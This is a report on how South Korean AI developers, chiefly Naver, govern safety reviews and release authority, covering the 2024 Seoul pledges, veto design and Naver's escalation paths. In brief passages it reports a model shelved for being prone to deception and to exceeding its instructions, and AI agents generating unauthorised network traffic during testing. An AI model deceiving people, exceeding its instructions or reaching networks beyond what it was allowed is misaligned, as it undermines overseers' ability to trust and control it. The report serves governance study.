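# Safety committees and release authority at Naver, Samsung and other Korean AI developers

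## The companies, their pledges and the decisions at issue

Naver, Samsung Electronics, Kakao, LG AI Research, SK Telecom and KT are among South Korea's main AI developers. Each has assigned a group to review whether its AI is safe. Depending on the company, that group may be a working group, an ethics committee, a governance council, a responsible-AI office or a board committee. Naver and Samsung also promised, in an international pledge of May 2024, to hold back any AI system whose most severe risks they cannot control. South Korea's general AI law, the AI Basic Act, took effect in January 2026.

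How much a review body matters depends on its release authority, which is its power to delay, put conditions on or stop the release of a model or service. The business unit that builds or runs a product gains from its launch, so it has good reasons to go ahead on schedule, and the chief executive may share them. Reviewers who disagree may have powers ranging from giving advice to blocking the launch.

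### The six companies

Naver runs Korea's leading search engine, together with shopping, map and payment services, and builds its own large language models under the name HyperCLOVA X. *'독자 AI' 다음 수는?* (이, 2026) describes a laboratory at Naver's head office that does long-range research and a subsidiary, Naver Cloud, that develops models for particular industries and sells them to businesses. Most people use HyperCLOVA X through Naver's own services, such as AI Tab, a search service that has run on a specialised version of the model since its full launch in June 2026. That month Naver Cloud also unveiled HyperCLOVA X SEED 4B, a small model for drones and tactical vehicles. *네이버 차세대 AI 모델, '사용량 1위' 中 넘어 글로벌 주도권 잡는다* (현, 2026) reported that a much larger HyperCLOVA X, with 500 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), was then in development.

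Samsung Electronics makes phones, home appliances and memory chips. It introduced its own family of AI models, Gauss, in 2023, but the public mostly knows its AI as a set of features on Galaxy phones. Some run on the phone, and some use models from Google.

Kakao operates KakaoTalk, South Korea's dominant messaging app, and heads a group that includes the bank KakaoBank and the payment company KakaoPay. It uses its Kanana models in its services and published several of them for download in 2025.

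Unlike the other companies, LG AI Research is a research institute, not a consumer business. *책임 있는 AI를 위한 기업의 노력과 시사점* (장, 노 and colleagues, 2024), a survey from a Korean software policy institute, describes it as the LG Group's think tank for AI. On 31 July 2026 it released K-EXAONE 2.0, a 750-billion-parameter model more than three times the size of its predecessor. *LG AI연구원, 국내 최대 750B 'K-엑사원 2.0' 공개* (권 and 서, 2026) reports that anyone may download the model and use it commercially. Two ministries already use an earlier LG model, EXAONE 4.5, and one of them uses it in a system for reviewing new drugs.

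SK Telecom and KT are telecommunications operators. SK Telecom released its current model, the 688-billion-parameter A.X K2, on the download platform Hugging Face, according to Telecompaper's *SKT releases 688 Bn-parameter AI model for industrial and consumer use*. In August 2026 it added a compressed version that needs four high-end Nvidia processors instead of eight, according to *SKT, 'A.X K2' 경량화 모델 무료 배포* (서, 2026). It has supplied the previous model to the defence ministry and plans to supply A.X K2 as well. In such sensitive fields the customer runs the model on its own closed network, the company's head of foundation models said in an interview summarised in *SKT 독파모 개발 총괄 "A.X K2, 일하는 AI로 무게중심 옮겨"* (안, 2026). KT develops the Mi:dm models, some of which it published for download in 2025, and works with Microsoft on AI and cloud services for government and finance.

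These ways of releasing AI differ in how easily a safety body can correct a mistake after release. Naver can change or switch off a search feature the same day. Samsung can send phones a software update, although the owner has to install it. LG AI Research and SK Telecom cannot recall an open-weight model, whose trained parameters they have published for download, because people keep the copies they downloaded. The review before publication is therefore almost the only chance to correct mistakes in those models.

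K-EXAONE 2.0 and A.X K2 were also entries in a government programme to develop Korean foundation models, the large general models on which developers build other products. On 18 August 2026 the science ministry announced that LG AI Research, SK Telecom and the start-up Upstage had passed the programme's second evaluation (안 and 서, 2026, *'국가대표 AI' 2차 관문 넘은 LG·SKT·업스테이지 "실사용·기술 경쟁력 높일 것"*). A reviewer who wanted to postpone the release of either model might therefore have had to argue against a government timetable as well as a commercial one.

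### The two pledges of May 2024

Britain and South Korea hosted the AI Seoul Summit on 21 and 22 May 2024. Companies made two easily confused sets of promises that week.

| | Frontier AI Safety Commitments | Seoul AI Business Pledge |
|---|---|---|
| Date | 21 May 2024 | 22 May 2024 |
| First signatories | 16 companies | 14 companies |
| Signatories among the six | Naver and Samsung Electronics | All six |
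| AI covered | Frontier AI only | AI in general |
| Limits on severe risk | Each company sets its own thresholds | None |
| Promise to withhold a system | Yes, in extreme cases | None |
| Published safety framework | Due by the AI summit in France in early 2025 | Not required |
| Legal force | Voluntary | Voluntary |

Naver and Samsung signed the Commitments alongside Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, China's Zhipu and others (UK government, *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East*, 2024). More organisations had joined by February 2025, but not Kakao, LG AI Research, SK Telecom or KT.

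Under the *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), which the document archive AGORA reproduces in full, a company first sets thresholds at which a severe risk would be intolerable unless adequately mitigated. It chooses them with input from trusted outsiders and, where appropriate, its home government, explains its choice, and gives examples of such situations. It then assesses its models against the thresholds before deployment and, as appropriate, before and during training. If a model reaches a threshold, the company applies safeguards and may continue to develop and deploy the model only if it judges the remaining risk to be below the threshold. If no safeguard can achieve that, signatories promise "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all".

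The company itself makes that judgement. Signatories should consider evaluations by independent testers and governments "as appropriate", but no outsider has to agree before a launch. In the sixth of the eight commitments, companies promise to develop and keep reviewing "internal accountability and governance frameworks" and to assign roles, responsibilities and sufficient resources for carrying out the earlier promises. The commitment does not require them to separate the people who judge the risk from the people who want the launch, or to give any committee a veto, so Naver and Samsung could meet it with very different arrangements.

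The Commitments also cover only frontier AI, defined as highly capable general-purpose systems that "match or exceed the capabilities present in the most advanced models". A Korean company could argue that a search model, or a small model on a phone, falls outside that definition, and for many products it would probably be right. The promise to withhold a dangerous system would then not apply to those products, however the company is organised.

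The two Korean signatories' publications differ accordingly. METR, an American non-profit that evaluates AI models, keeps an index of safety frameworks, which are published documents in which companies explain how they identify, assess and manage the risks of their AI. The index, *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, lists Naver's framework with those of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. It mentions Samsung's separately, as an "on-device" framework, next to a note that IBM has only summarised its existing practices. METR adds that listing a document does not mean endorsing its substance.

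The AI Seoul Summit's *Seoul AI Business Pledge* (2024) is broader and much less strict. Besides safety, it covers investment, help for small firms, education and access for disadvantaged groups. The passage closest to release decisions promises "robust internal governance and risk management policies", under which the companies are to identify and evaluate risks, feed the results of internal evaluations into a model's life cycle, and monitor and respond to safety incidents. The pledge attaches no consequence to a bad result, so a company could do all of this and still release a model that its own evaluators considered too dangerous.

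Signatories of the Business Pledge "recognize" the stricter Frontier AI Safety Commitments and undertake to work in line with them. But they recognise a United Nations resolution and an international code of conduct in the same sentence, and a general undertaking to work in line with three documents is a weak basis for a duty to withhold a product. It would therefore be wrong to hold Kakao, LG AI Research, SK Telecom or KT to thresholds that they never agreed to set.

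Neither pledge has an enforcement mechanism. Lee Jong-ho, then Korea's science minister, called the Business Pledge a "voluntary commitment", according to The Korea Times' *Global tech giants call for responsible AI development at Seoul forum*. Yoshua Bengio, the Canadian AI researcher who led the international scientific report on AI safety, welcomed the Frontier Commitments but also called them voluntary, and said regulation would have to accompany them. The nearest thing to a check on the Business Pledge was a science ministry conference in November 2024, where all six companies described their own progress on risk management and internal governance, according to Asia Business Daily's *Samsung, Naver, and Others "Will Create Trustworthy AI"... Public-Private Discussions on Safety*.

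### What a safety determination is

A safety determination is a decision about whether an AI model or service is safe enough to release or keep running. An everyday example is Naver's planned personal agent, which will search, book and shop on a user's behalf and which Naver aims to launch before the end of 2026. Choi Soo-yeon, Naver's chief executive, has said that users will decide on payments and final bookings themselves, and that the agent will ask for confirmation before it sends an email or adds a calendar entry (박, 2026, *네이버, ‘실행’하는 AI 에이전트로 승부수…AI 팩토리 수익화 속도*).

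Somebody at Naver has to decide whether those precautions are enough. Suppose testers found that the agent sometimes addressed an email to the wrong person, and that most users tapped "confirm" without reading it. Naver could launch anyway, launch without the email function, or wait for a better design. Even with these results, someone would have to judge how many misdirected emails are tolerable and whether a better design would justify the delay. That person would also have to consider outside models, because the agent combines them with Naver's own.

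Choi described the app on 12 November 2026, the day Naver reported that quarterly operating profit had fallen 20.9 percent from a year earlier as its spending on AI rose. Those results would make it awkward for anyone to ask for two more months of testing.

A safety determination is distinct from the measurements behind it. 권 and 서 report that LG AI Research published an average score of 94.6 for K-EXAONE 2.0 on two safety benchmarks, ahead of several Chinese models. The score is useful information about the model, but it does not show who decided that 94.6 was good enough, or whether a score of 80 would have delayed the release. A determination is also distinct from release authority. A safety team may conclude that a product is unsafe and have no power to stop it, while an executive with that power may never have seen the team's conclusion.

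Four kinds of body may make a safety determination, and a large company can have all of them at once:

- The project team that builds the product usually makes the first one, often without calling it that. It knows the system best, but it generally belongs to the business unit that wants the launch.
- A safety office is a permanent staff that writes policy, tests systems or advises project teams. KT's Responsible AI Center, which dates from April 2024, is one example in the survey by 장 and colleagues; Naver's Future AI Center, which reports directly to the chief executive, is another.
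- An executive committee brings together senior managers from several departments or companies. Kakao's technology ethics committee, for instance, began monthly meetings of chief technology officers from across the group in July 2022.
- A board committee consists of directors who supervise the management. It has the highest rank and the least contact with the product, so it depends heavily on escalation, the passing of a safety concern up to a more senior body for decision.

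Seniority alone does not reliably indicate which of these bodies can stop a launch. A junior engineer who must approve a release before it launches has more influence over it than a board committee that learns of a problem afterwards.

### Where the evidence comes from

Most public evidence about these bodies comes from the companies' own safety frameworks, their annual, sustainability and ethics reports, and their statements to journalists. The pledges and the AI Basic Act show what the companies have promised or must do. News reports and outside studies often add less than they seem to, because many draw on the same company documents.

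장 and colleagues surveyed Korean and foreign companies, choosing their Korean examples mainly from companies that had described their work on responsible AI in sustainability and business reports. They did not cover Samsung. They conclude that the heads of dedicated AI safety bodies mostly hold executive rank and can halt or change the development and deployment of high-risk models. Yet their descriptions of the bodies at Kakao, KT and SK Telecom cover reviewing, policy work, research and coordination, and mention no power to halt anything. The conclusion may be true of some of the foreign companies in the survey, but it is weak evidence about those three Korean ones.

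The same survey cites *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* (2023), in which Ali and colleagues found that ethics staff in companies struggled with a lack of authority, frequent reorganisations and a culture that put product launches first. These findings are a reason for caution about organisation charts, since a body that looks well placed in one year's annual report may have lost its leader, or its place in the company, by the next.

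If a company publishes a rule that it will not deploy a certain kind of system, outsiders can hold it to the rule and employees can cite it in internal arguments. But the rule is weak evidence of how often the company applies it, since few companies would want to publicise a launch that their safety committee opposed and failed to prevent. A company that reports no cancelled products may still have cancelled one on safety grounds and kept quiet for commercial reasons. The Frontier AI Safety Commitments allow signatories to withhold sensitive commercial information when the harm from disclosing it would be disproportionate to the public benefit. The most convincing evidence would be a documented case that identifies the product, the body that objected and what then happened to the launch.

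## What authority over a release consists of

Release authority comes in levels, from little more than a right to comment up to the power to make the final decision. If reviewers find that a personal agent sends some emails to the wrong person, their level of authority determines what they can do about it.

| Grade | What the reviewers can do | What happens to the email agent |
|---|---|---|
| Advising | Give an opinion that managers may ignore | They recommend removing the email function, and the agent launches with it |
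| Requiring a written answer | Make the managers reply before launch | The product head explains in writing why the error rate is acceptable, then launches |
| Requiring a fix | Order a change, but not check it before launch | The team must add a clearer confirmation screen and decides for itself when the screen is good enough |
| Holding the release | Keep the product back until they have checked the fix | The launch waits while the reviewers retest the screen |
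| Refusing the release | Say no, whatever fix the team offers | The agent does not launch |
| Deciding on appeal | Settle a dispute between reviewers and business unit | The product head appeals against the refusal and has to accept the ruling |

A committee that can only advise has no release authority, because its advice neither delays a launch nor puts a condition on it. Requiring managers to answer the advice in writing is a small condition, but a manager who has to sign a statement that the error rate is acceptable may decide to lower the rate first.

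The American developer OpenAI has bodies near both ends of this scale. OpenAI (2025) described a Safety Advisory Group that makes recommendations to the leadership, and a Safety and Security Committee of directors that can delay a release until the company has dealt with their concerns. Under a memorandum between OpenAI and the California Attorney General (2025), the committee can also halt a release that the company's risk thresholds would permit. Without that clause, the company could avoid a refusal by setting lenient thresholds.

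A committee's refusal to approve a release is final only if nobody can override it. Schuett, Reuel and Carlier (2023), in *How to design an AI ethics board*, give the example of a contract that lets a company's directors overrule its ethics board by the same voting majority that the board reached. The only ethics board they knew of that could make binding decisions was Meta's Oversight Board, which rules on Facebook and Instagram posts, not product releases. An outside board can hold a company to a contract, but the worst legal consequence of breaking it is liability. They thought it would be very difficult, if not impossible, to make an internal board's decisions legally binding. An internal committee's veto therefore depends on the company's own rules, which its leadership can usually rewrite.

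### Formal power and power in practice

A committee may have a formal veto and never change a launch. There is some evidence that OpenAI's committee, which had four members according to Fortune (2025), has used its authority. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign group critical of OpenAI's restructuring, reports that the committee's chair, Zico Kolter, testified in court that it had twice formally requested a delay. Kolter added that the committee's requests for more data had delayed models on many other occasions. A committee can therefore delay a launch just by asking for information, if the launch needs its final review and it can wait for the answer.

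The same group found no public evidence that the committee has its own staff. Its members are part-time directors, and all except Kolter also sit on the board of the company they supervise.

OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra in September 2026, and *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026) reported the company's confirmation. *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call* (Jackson, 2026) reported that Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model was more prone to deception than its predecessors and more likely to exceed its instructions. This is good evidence that poor safety results can stop a launch at OpenAI, but weaker evidence about the committee's veto, because management may have made the decision without the committee.

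Some bodies have strong powers but never use the strongest. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) cites Switzerland's financial regulator, which worried about Credit Suisse for years and used many of its powers, but never the most severe, before the bank collapsed in 2023. The paper nevertheless advises against judging reviewers by how many launches they stop, since frequent stops may reflect vigilant reviewers or careless product teams. It favors counting the decisions that changed after a challenge.

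Commercial pressure can also weaken an oversight body that nobody openly opposes. *Ethics Suppression in AI Development* (2026) compares four organisations, all with established governance frameworks and public commitments to responsible AI. None rejected those principles, but competition still limited what ethical oversight achieved. Four cases are a small sample, but the finding fits the earlier interviews in which ethics staff complained of too little authority.

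### What the grade depends on

If only the business unit can request a review, it also decides which products go unreviewed. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) proposes a single American project under a board with legal powers. By contrast, any worried member of staff there could trigger a first halt, though longer pauses would need increasingly senior approval. Before training resumed, the technical team would have to show the board evidence that continuing was safe.

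What happens when reviewers don't respond matters just as much. Before a rocket launch, as Rosenbacke and colleagues point out, the controllers ask every station in turn, and a single "no-go" holds the rocket. A company could instead let a product launch on Friday unless the reviewers object by Thursday. If the committee fails to reach a quorum, the minimum number of members for a valid vote, the product would launch under the Friday rule but be held under the rocket rule.

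Reviewers also take a personal risk if the people they criticise control their jobs or budgets. NASA has a separate team, with its own managers and budget, check software that could endanger astronauts. Meta finances its Oversight Board through a trust that it funds several years in advance. The board's annual budget was $20 million when Schuett and colleagues wrote. Schuett and colleagues would also forbid a company to remove board members because of their decisions.

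Secure reviewers can still be badly informed. A company may withhold results, deliver them late or bury them in long documents, sometimes without meaning to, so Schuett and colleagues suggest that boards also gather information themselves, for instance by asking trusted employees. But the employees may not know either. Rosenbacke and colleagues recount that in May 2026 OpenAI's engineers noticed some unauthorised network traffic from AI agents in training and testing, but understood its wider significance only after an audit in July. Even a committee with strong powers could hardly have acted in May on a danger that nobody had yet recognised.

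Reviewers need to hear of a plan before the company commits to it. Axon, which makes police equipment, announced taser-equipped drones for schools without first consulting its AI ethics board, and nine of the board's eleven members resigned. Resignations can embarrass a company and may influence it, but they also leave fewer critics on the board.

Management has less control over a committee of outsiders than over one of insiders, which it can disband. But outsiders take longer to learn how the company works, and they hear less of what happens there. Choosing outsiders also carries risks. Google closed an external AI council a week after announcing it, following protests over some of its members.

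Korean experts appear to support outside checks less than overseas experts do. 정 (2024), in *AGI 안전 및 거버넌스 관행(practice)에 관한 국내외 전문가 인식 비교*, asked 96 Korean experts to rate safety practices for developers of artificial general intelligence, meaning AI about as capable as people across a wide range of tasks. On a scale from −2 to 2, Korean and overseas experts both rated internal audit 1.29. Korean experts rated outside audits of a company's governance 0.85, while overseas experts rated them 1.34. Both groups gave 1.43 to a rule that at least two people must make any major decision about developing or releasing a model.

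### Three lines of defence

Many companies organise their risk management in three lines of defence, a model that spread widely after the financial crisis of 2007–2008. It separates those who run an activity, those who oversee its risks and those who check both independently. In *Three lines of defense against risks from AI* (December 2022), Jonas Schuett, then at the Centre for the Governance of AI in Oxford, worked out how AI companies could apply the model. He and two co-authors published the study of ethics boards the following April. Both papers predate the Seoul pledges.

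In an AI company, researchers and product managers form the first line, which builds the system and manages its risks. A risk or compliance team, the second line, gives them expert help and monitors and challenges their work. Internal audit, the third line, examines the work of both and reports to the board of directors. Without internal audit, the directors depend heavily on what the executives tell them.

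A safety office might help design the email agent's confirmation screen and later have to judge whether the screen is safe. The model allows this, because help and challenge both belong to the second line. But the office would be judging its own work, and after months of collaboration its staff might want the launch as much as the product team does. Schuett reports the same criticism from finance, where risk staff were too close to the people seeking profits and did not always realise that they saw only what those people chose to show them.

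Under the model, internal audit checks whether the office really challenges anyone, but this check will usually come too late for the launch in question. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) cites an average of about 110 days between major model releases, while companies typically audit even high-risk areas once a year, so three models could come out between audits. A faster, more limited review still takes six to eight weeks.

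A better remedy is to split the role, so that whoever designs a safeguard does not approve it. Gomez and colleagues describe a similar precaution for auditors, a cooling-off period before they audit controls they recently helped design. In a company with few specialists, the reviewer may then know the system less well.

The three lines do not determine who decides about a release. Schuett counts a legal team as second line only if it has no decision-making power. A safety office that can hold a launch has that power, so it no longer fits neatly into the second line, and someone else has to check how it uses the power. A company can also have all three lines working well and still have nobody below the chief executive who can stop a product.

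Schuett found no high-quality study of whether the model reduces risk, although 75 percent of the internal auditors in a large 2015 survey said their organisations followed it. A newer paper, *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng and Balayn, 2026), reviews 161 empirical studies based on interviews, surveys, workshops and similar methods. These methods are good for learning how practitioners work, but they cannot easily show that a committee prevented harm.

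Recent work on internal audit addresses release decisions more directly. Schuett argued for an internal audit function in *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function* (2023), and Gomez and colleagues now propose that auditors examine safety committees, release gates and the controls on overriding them. Under their proposal, a launch without the required safety approval could trigger a special audit. They also warn that a company can have good procedures and still have bad engineering. The credit agency Equifax had documented its risks and incident policies before its 2017 data breach, but had not repaired the known flaws that the attackers used.

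An audit can also be too narrow. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gives G42, an AI company from Abu Dhabi, 25 percent for its internal audit, because G42 promises to check compliance with its policy but does not mention checking whether the policy covers the right risks.

### The dispute over vetoes

Supporters of an independent veto point out that much of the harm from a launch may fall on people outside the company rather than on the business unit that wants it. *Dial E for Ethical Enforcement* (Sahoo, Jain and colleagues, 2026), a paper on military uses of AI, argues that statements on responsible AI serve a company's reputation and have no connection to its decisions. It calls for a formal power to halt the use or distribution of research when there is a credible risk that someone will weaponize it. *Risk assessment at AGI companies* (Koessler and Schuett,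 2023) asks only that companies set up processes to ensure that risk assessments affect decisions. A veto can have this effect even if nobody uses it, because a product team that fears a refusal has good reason to consult the reviewers early.

The case for leaving the decision with executives is that they know the product and can weigh the benefits of a delay against its harms, which may include keeping a less safe version in use. If they decide badly, the board can dismiss them. A reviewer who can only say no may refuse too often, because they risk blame for a harmful launch and get little credit for a useful one. Schuett warns that splitting responsibility between executives can dilute it. He and his co-authors add that other teams may assess risks less carefully if they expect an ethics board to do it for them.

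Some critics think a company should not decide whether to release its own models. Jackson agreed with the cancellation of GPT-6.1 Astra but thought OpenAI should not have been the one to decide. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) objects that people affected by the leading developers' releases have no way to contest them.

The executives' case is strongest for faults that quickly become apparent and annoy the company's own customers, because the company then bears the consequences. It is weaker for rare or slow harms, which may appear after the responsible executive has received a bonus and left the job. Executives' better knowledge of the product also matters less than it seems. A reviewer needs deep knowledge to certify that a system is safe, but much less to notice that nobody has run an important test and to hold the release until somebody does.

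Rosenbacke and colleagues propose a compromise for outside supervisors: a short emergency stop that only an independent body can extend, a fast right of appeal, and a published record of who made each override and why. Three of the four authors work on tools for reviewing decisions, and they rely on theory and on older institutions such as banking supervision, not on trials in AI companies. Still, a company could adopt much the same rules internally. Executives would decide on ordinary launches but would have to sign any decision to overrule a reviewer. That seems enough for a search feature that the company can switch off the same day. There is a good case for also requiring the reviewers' consent before releasing an open-weight model, because the company cannot recall it.

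## How a safety concern reaches Naver's board

Naver has published two accounts of how a safety concern moves up the company, one in June 2024 and one in July 2026. In both, the board of directors or its risk management committee makes the final decision, and a risk management working group sits below the board. In the 2024 account, that group chooses which concerns reach the directors.

### The path under ASF Beta

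Naver's *AI Safety Framework (ASF)* (2024), known as ASF Beta, names three bodies. Naver had no personal agent at the time, but the example of the misdirected emails shows how they would work together.

The concern would go first to the Future AI Center, where working-level teams from across the company discuss the risks of AI systems. The agent's developers might meet there with lawyers or the staff who run Naver's mail service. If they agreed on a clearer confirmation screen, the matter would probably end there. Under ASF Beta, the Center can host these discussions but has no decision-making power.

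The Center did have good access to the top of the company. Naver created it on 1 January 2024 and placed it directly under the chief executive, according to Asia Business Daily's *Naver Establishes AI Safety Research Organization Directly Under CEO Choi Su-yeon*. Its head, Ha Jung-woo, also ran Naver Cloud's AI Innovation Center and oversaw AI strategy with a team of about 100. But Naver had asked the Center both to advance its AI technology and to make it safer, so Ha would have had responsibilities on both sides of an argument over delaying the agent.

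If the discussion left the problem unsolved, the risk management working group would decide whether to raise it to the board. The board or its risk management committee would then make the final decision. ASF Beta does not list the working group's members or its criteria for raising a problem.

The Korean version of Naver's *AI Safety Framework (ASF)* (2024), unlike the English version, defines AI systems to include services as well as models, so a concern about an agent would clearly belong on this path. In the Korean text, the working group judges which matters to "report" to the board, while the English text uses "raise". Managers can report a matter to directors only to inform them, without asking for a decision.

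In the Korean version, Naver also says it is still putting the management structure in place and lists making it more concrete as a future task. ASF Beta is therefore good evidence of what Naver planned in 2024 but weaker evidence of what its staff did. Both versions are dated 17 June 2024, but their covers name the AI Safety Center as the document's manager. Naver created that office only in March 2026, so it must have revised at least the covers since then.

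ASF Beta has rules for holding back a risky system until safeguards work, but it does not assign that decision to any of the three bodies. It also does not require a project team to bring a concern to the Future AI Center. A team that believed its new confirmation screen had solved the problem could launch the agent without starting the process.

### The path under ASF 2.0

Naver's *AI Safety Framework 2.0* (2026) replaces the three bodies with three layers. Naver's services now often combine several models, some its own and some from outside, so Naver wanted to review the whole service as well as each model. The agent's email fault could occur even if each model passed its own tests, for example if the agent picked the wrong address when one model sent a name to another.

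The first layer is the service operations teams. They plan and run AI services, develop models, and carry out the framework under the AI Safety Center's guidance. They would normally be the first to see the misdirected emails.

The second layer contains the AI Safety Center, a permanent office under the Chief Corporate Responsibility Officer. Naver abbreviates this title to CRO, which at many other companies means chief risk officer. Asia Business Daily's *NAVER Appoints Three New C-Level Leaders to "Enhance AI Competitiveness"* reported that Yoo Bong-seok, then head of the policy and risk management division, would take up the post on 1 February 2026. Yoo oversees company-wide policy and the company-wide risk management system, according to Digital Today.

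The risk management working group is in this layer too. ASF 2.0 lists the group in brackets after the CRO's title, which suggests that it belongs to Yoo's organisation. The third layer is the board, with the risk management committee also in brackets.

| | ASF Beta (June 2024) | ASF 2.0 (July 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Who handles a concern first | Future AI Center, with teams from across the company | Service teams, guided by the AI Safety Center |
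| Where the specialist office sits | Directly under the chief executive | Under the Chief Corporate Responsibility Officer |
| Role of the risk management working group | Determines what to raise to the board | Named, but its role is not described |
| Final decision | Board or its risk management committee | Board or its risk management committee |
| Whether a launch waits for the decision | Not stated | Not stated |

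Under the new framework, the agent's team would discuss the emails with the AI Safety Center and build any remedy they agreed on. If they disagreed, the Center would presumably take the matter to Yoo and the working group, which might take it to the committee. Naver has described the layers but not how a concern moves between them, so this order is an inference from the organisation chart.

ASF 2.0 also provides for safety evaluations to determine whether a service meets Naver's standards, but it does not make any one body responsible for that determination. If the service team decides that its own agent has passed, the Center may have nothing to escalate.

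The path is even less clear for a model that Naver Cloud sells or publishes separately from any Naver service. The AI Safety Center belongs to "Team Naver", the name for Naver and its affiliates, and covers everything from models to services. Its work should therefore include concerns about Naver Cloud's small model for drones and tactical vehicles. But Naver Cloud is a separate company, and ASF 2.0 does not explain how a concern would get from Naver Cloud's managers to the parent company's board.

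The layers resemble the three lines of defence, except that the third is made up of directors rather than internal auditors who report to them. ASF 2.0 does not give anyone the separate task of checking whether the Center challenges the service teams or whether the working group passes on what it should.

### How independent the AI Safety Center is

According to Naver, the Center "maintains its independence" while it supports and trains the service teams. Its place in the company gives this claim some support. The reshuffle that promoted Yoo also made Kim Kwang-hyun chief data and content officer, responsible for bringing AI agents to the Naver app and the company's main services. A dispute over the email agent could therefore set Kim's teams against Yoo's Center, with a different senior executive behind each, whereas in 2024 Ha would have been responsible for both sides.

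The Center is less clearly independent of the people above it. ASF 2.0 does not specify the Center's budget, staff size or head, and it has no rule against dismissing the head for an unwelcome finding. The Center also lacks the Future AI Center's direct line to the chief executive. If Yoo disagrees with the Center about the agent, the framework gives the Center no other way to reach the directors. Its staff may have one in practice, such as a standing invitation to the committee, but the published text does not mention it.

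The move has probably brought safety work closer to policy and law and further from research. That helps if the main danger is a manager who wants to launch too soon, but it may hurt if the danger is technical and hard to recognise, because the Center then depends on model developers in the first layer to notice and explain it.

### CHEC and CHEC 2.0

Most concerns at Naver should come up long before the board is involved, during the CHEC process (Consultation on Human-centered AI's Ethical Considerations). Naver has used CHEC since 2022 to apply its 2021 AI ethics principles to new services. Naver says on its website that its AI Policy team offers consultations to service developers, with help from outside experts such as the Seoul National University AI Policy Initiative.

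Park Woo Chul, a lawyer in Naver's policy and risk management staff, presented CHEC at the United Nations in Geneva in December 2024. In its press release on the event, Naver (2024) contrasted CHEC with "unilateral inspections" and described it as an exchange that begins when a team plans a service. Starting then makes advice easier to follow. If a reviewer suggests at the planning stage that the first version of the agent leave out email, the team loses very little, but making the same change two weeks before the launch would mean throwing away finished work.

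Park also said that the collaboration should match the needs of service managers, and warned against empty principles. Advisers who ignore managers' needs tend to produce principles that nobody can use. But a manager's most urgent need is often to launch on time, and an adviser who depends on managers' goodwill may find it hard to tell them to delay a launch.

Ha said on the same occasion that Naver was "effectively enforcing" its safety policies, but the press release gives no example of a service that CHEC changed or delayed.

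CHEC 2.0, which came with the new framework, covers safety as well as ethics and runs from the planning of a service to its evaluation after launch. The AI Safety Center now works with the service teams in this process. Naver also intends to use it to track how all its services use AI.

Neither framework specifies who starts a consultation. Under the original CHEC, a service team may have had to ask for one. Naver calls CHEC 2.0 "company-wide", which suggests that every AI service should go through it whether or not its team asks. But if the Center relies on teams to report their own use of AI, it could still miss an AI feature that a team added to an existing service without reporting it.

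It is also uncertain whether the advice binds a service team. The Korean text of ASF Beta calls the original CHEC an advisory process, and nothing in Naver's descriptions obliged a team to follow the advice. ASF 2.0 uses firmer language. It says service teams are to implement the framework "in accordance with the guidance of the AI Safety Center", which an employee would reasonably read as an instruction. Yet the framework does not require the Center's approval before a launch and sets no consequence for disregarding the guidance. Under the framework's text, the Center can do more than advise and may be able to require a fix, but it has no stated power to hold back the agent until it has checked the new confirmation screen.

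AI Tab, a search service, is the only service Naver has publicly linked to CHEC 2.0. Lee (2026), in *Naver Overhauls AI Safety Framework… Expands Scrutiny to Include Users and Services*, reported that Naver said it had reviewed AI Tab's safety at every stage from design to launch. AI Tab fully launched only three months after Naver created the Center. If design work began before March, other staff must have carried out the earliest reviews.

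Lee added that Naver plans to use CHEC 2.0 for both upcoming services and those already launched. However, the AI Tab case is weak evidence of release authority, because Lee's report does not mention any problem the reviewers found, any advice the team resisted or any change to the launch date.

### The working group as a filter

Naver needs someone below the board to pick out the few concerns that deserve the directors' time. Its services have tens of millions of users, and directors who received every complaint about a wrong answer would soon stop reading them. But if the working group does not pass a concern up, the board never decides on it.

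Suppose the AI Safety Center thinks the agent misdirects too many emails, while the service team thinks the confirmation screen is good enough. Under ASF Beta, the working group can choose what the board hears but cannot settle the dispute. It could treat the disagreement as serious and send it to the committee, or treat it as an ordinary product fault. If it treated it as a product fault, the decision would fall back to the service team or the executives above it, who could launch the agent, and the working group would in effect have allowed the launch without having to approve it.

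The group might postpone its decision to the next meeting in good faith. The first test results may be uncertain, or the service team may promise a fix by the end of the month, so asking for more data could be sensible. But neither framework requires a launch to wait while the group considers a concern. If the agent's launch date falls before that meeting, the service team can launch it without having to persuade the group.

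ASF 2.0 keeps the filter but no longer describes what it does. Its text on the second layer covers only the AI Safety Center. The working group may still choose what goes to the board, or the Center or Yoo may now do so. If the group does belong to Yoo's organisation, Yoo supervises both the office that identifies concerns and the group that selects them. Yoo could then call Kim and settle the email problem in an afternoon, which no board committee could do, but a single misjudgement by Yoo could also end the matter.

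Naver could keep the filter and make it safer with three changes. It could send certain test results to the committee automatically. At present, even for its highest risk category, ASF 2.0 calls for an impact assessment before launch and further evaluations afterwards, but does not mention the board. The working group could also give the directors a short list of the concerns it had kept back, with its reasons, so that they could ask about any that worried them. Finally, Naver could give the head of the AI Safety Center the right to go to the committee directly. The last change would help most in a dispute, since it does not depend on the working group recognising its own mistake.

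Naver promises to seek advice from independent outside experts in safety evaluations and "key decision-making processes". Outside experts might well notice a concern that managers had grown used to. But the framework does not give them access to the working group's decisions, and Naver would invite them into a decision only if it considered that decision important enough.

### What is known about the committee

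ASF 2.0 calls the board the final decision-making body for the AI safety matters it covers. This could mean that the directors approve the framework itself, set the level of risk the company accepts, or rule on a particular launch. Only the last would give them release authority over the email agent. Neither framework requires the committee's approval for any launch or provides for an urgent meeting.

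Neither names the committee's members, gives the number of its meetings or mentions any AI safety matter it has decided. A search found no public record of these details or of any AI safety item on the committee's agenda. Naver writes that it regularly shares its safety work through publications such as the NAVER AI Safety Progress Report, but the search did not find a copy of that report.

The missing details about who sits on the committee and how often it meets matter for the agent. Executives on the committee might want the launch they are judging, while outside directors would depend more on what the working group told them. A committee that met once a quarter might not meet between a failed test in November and a launch in December.

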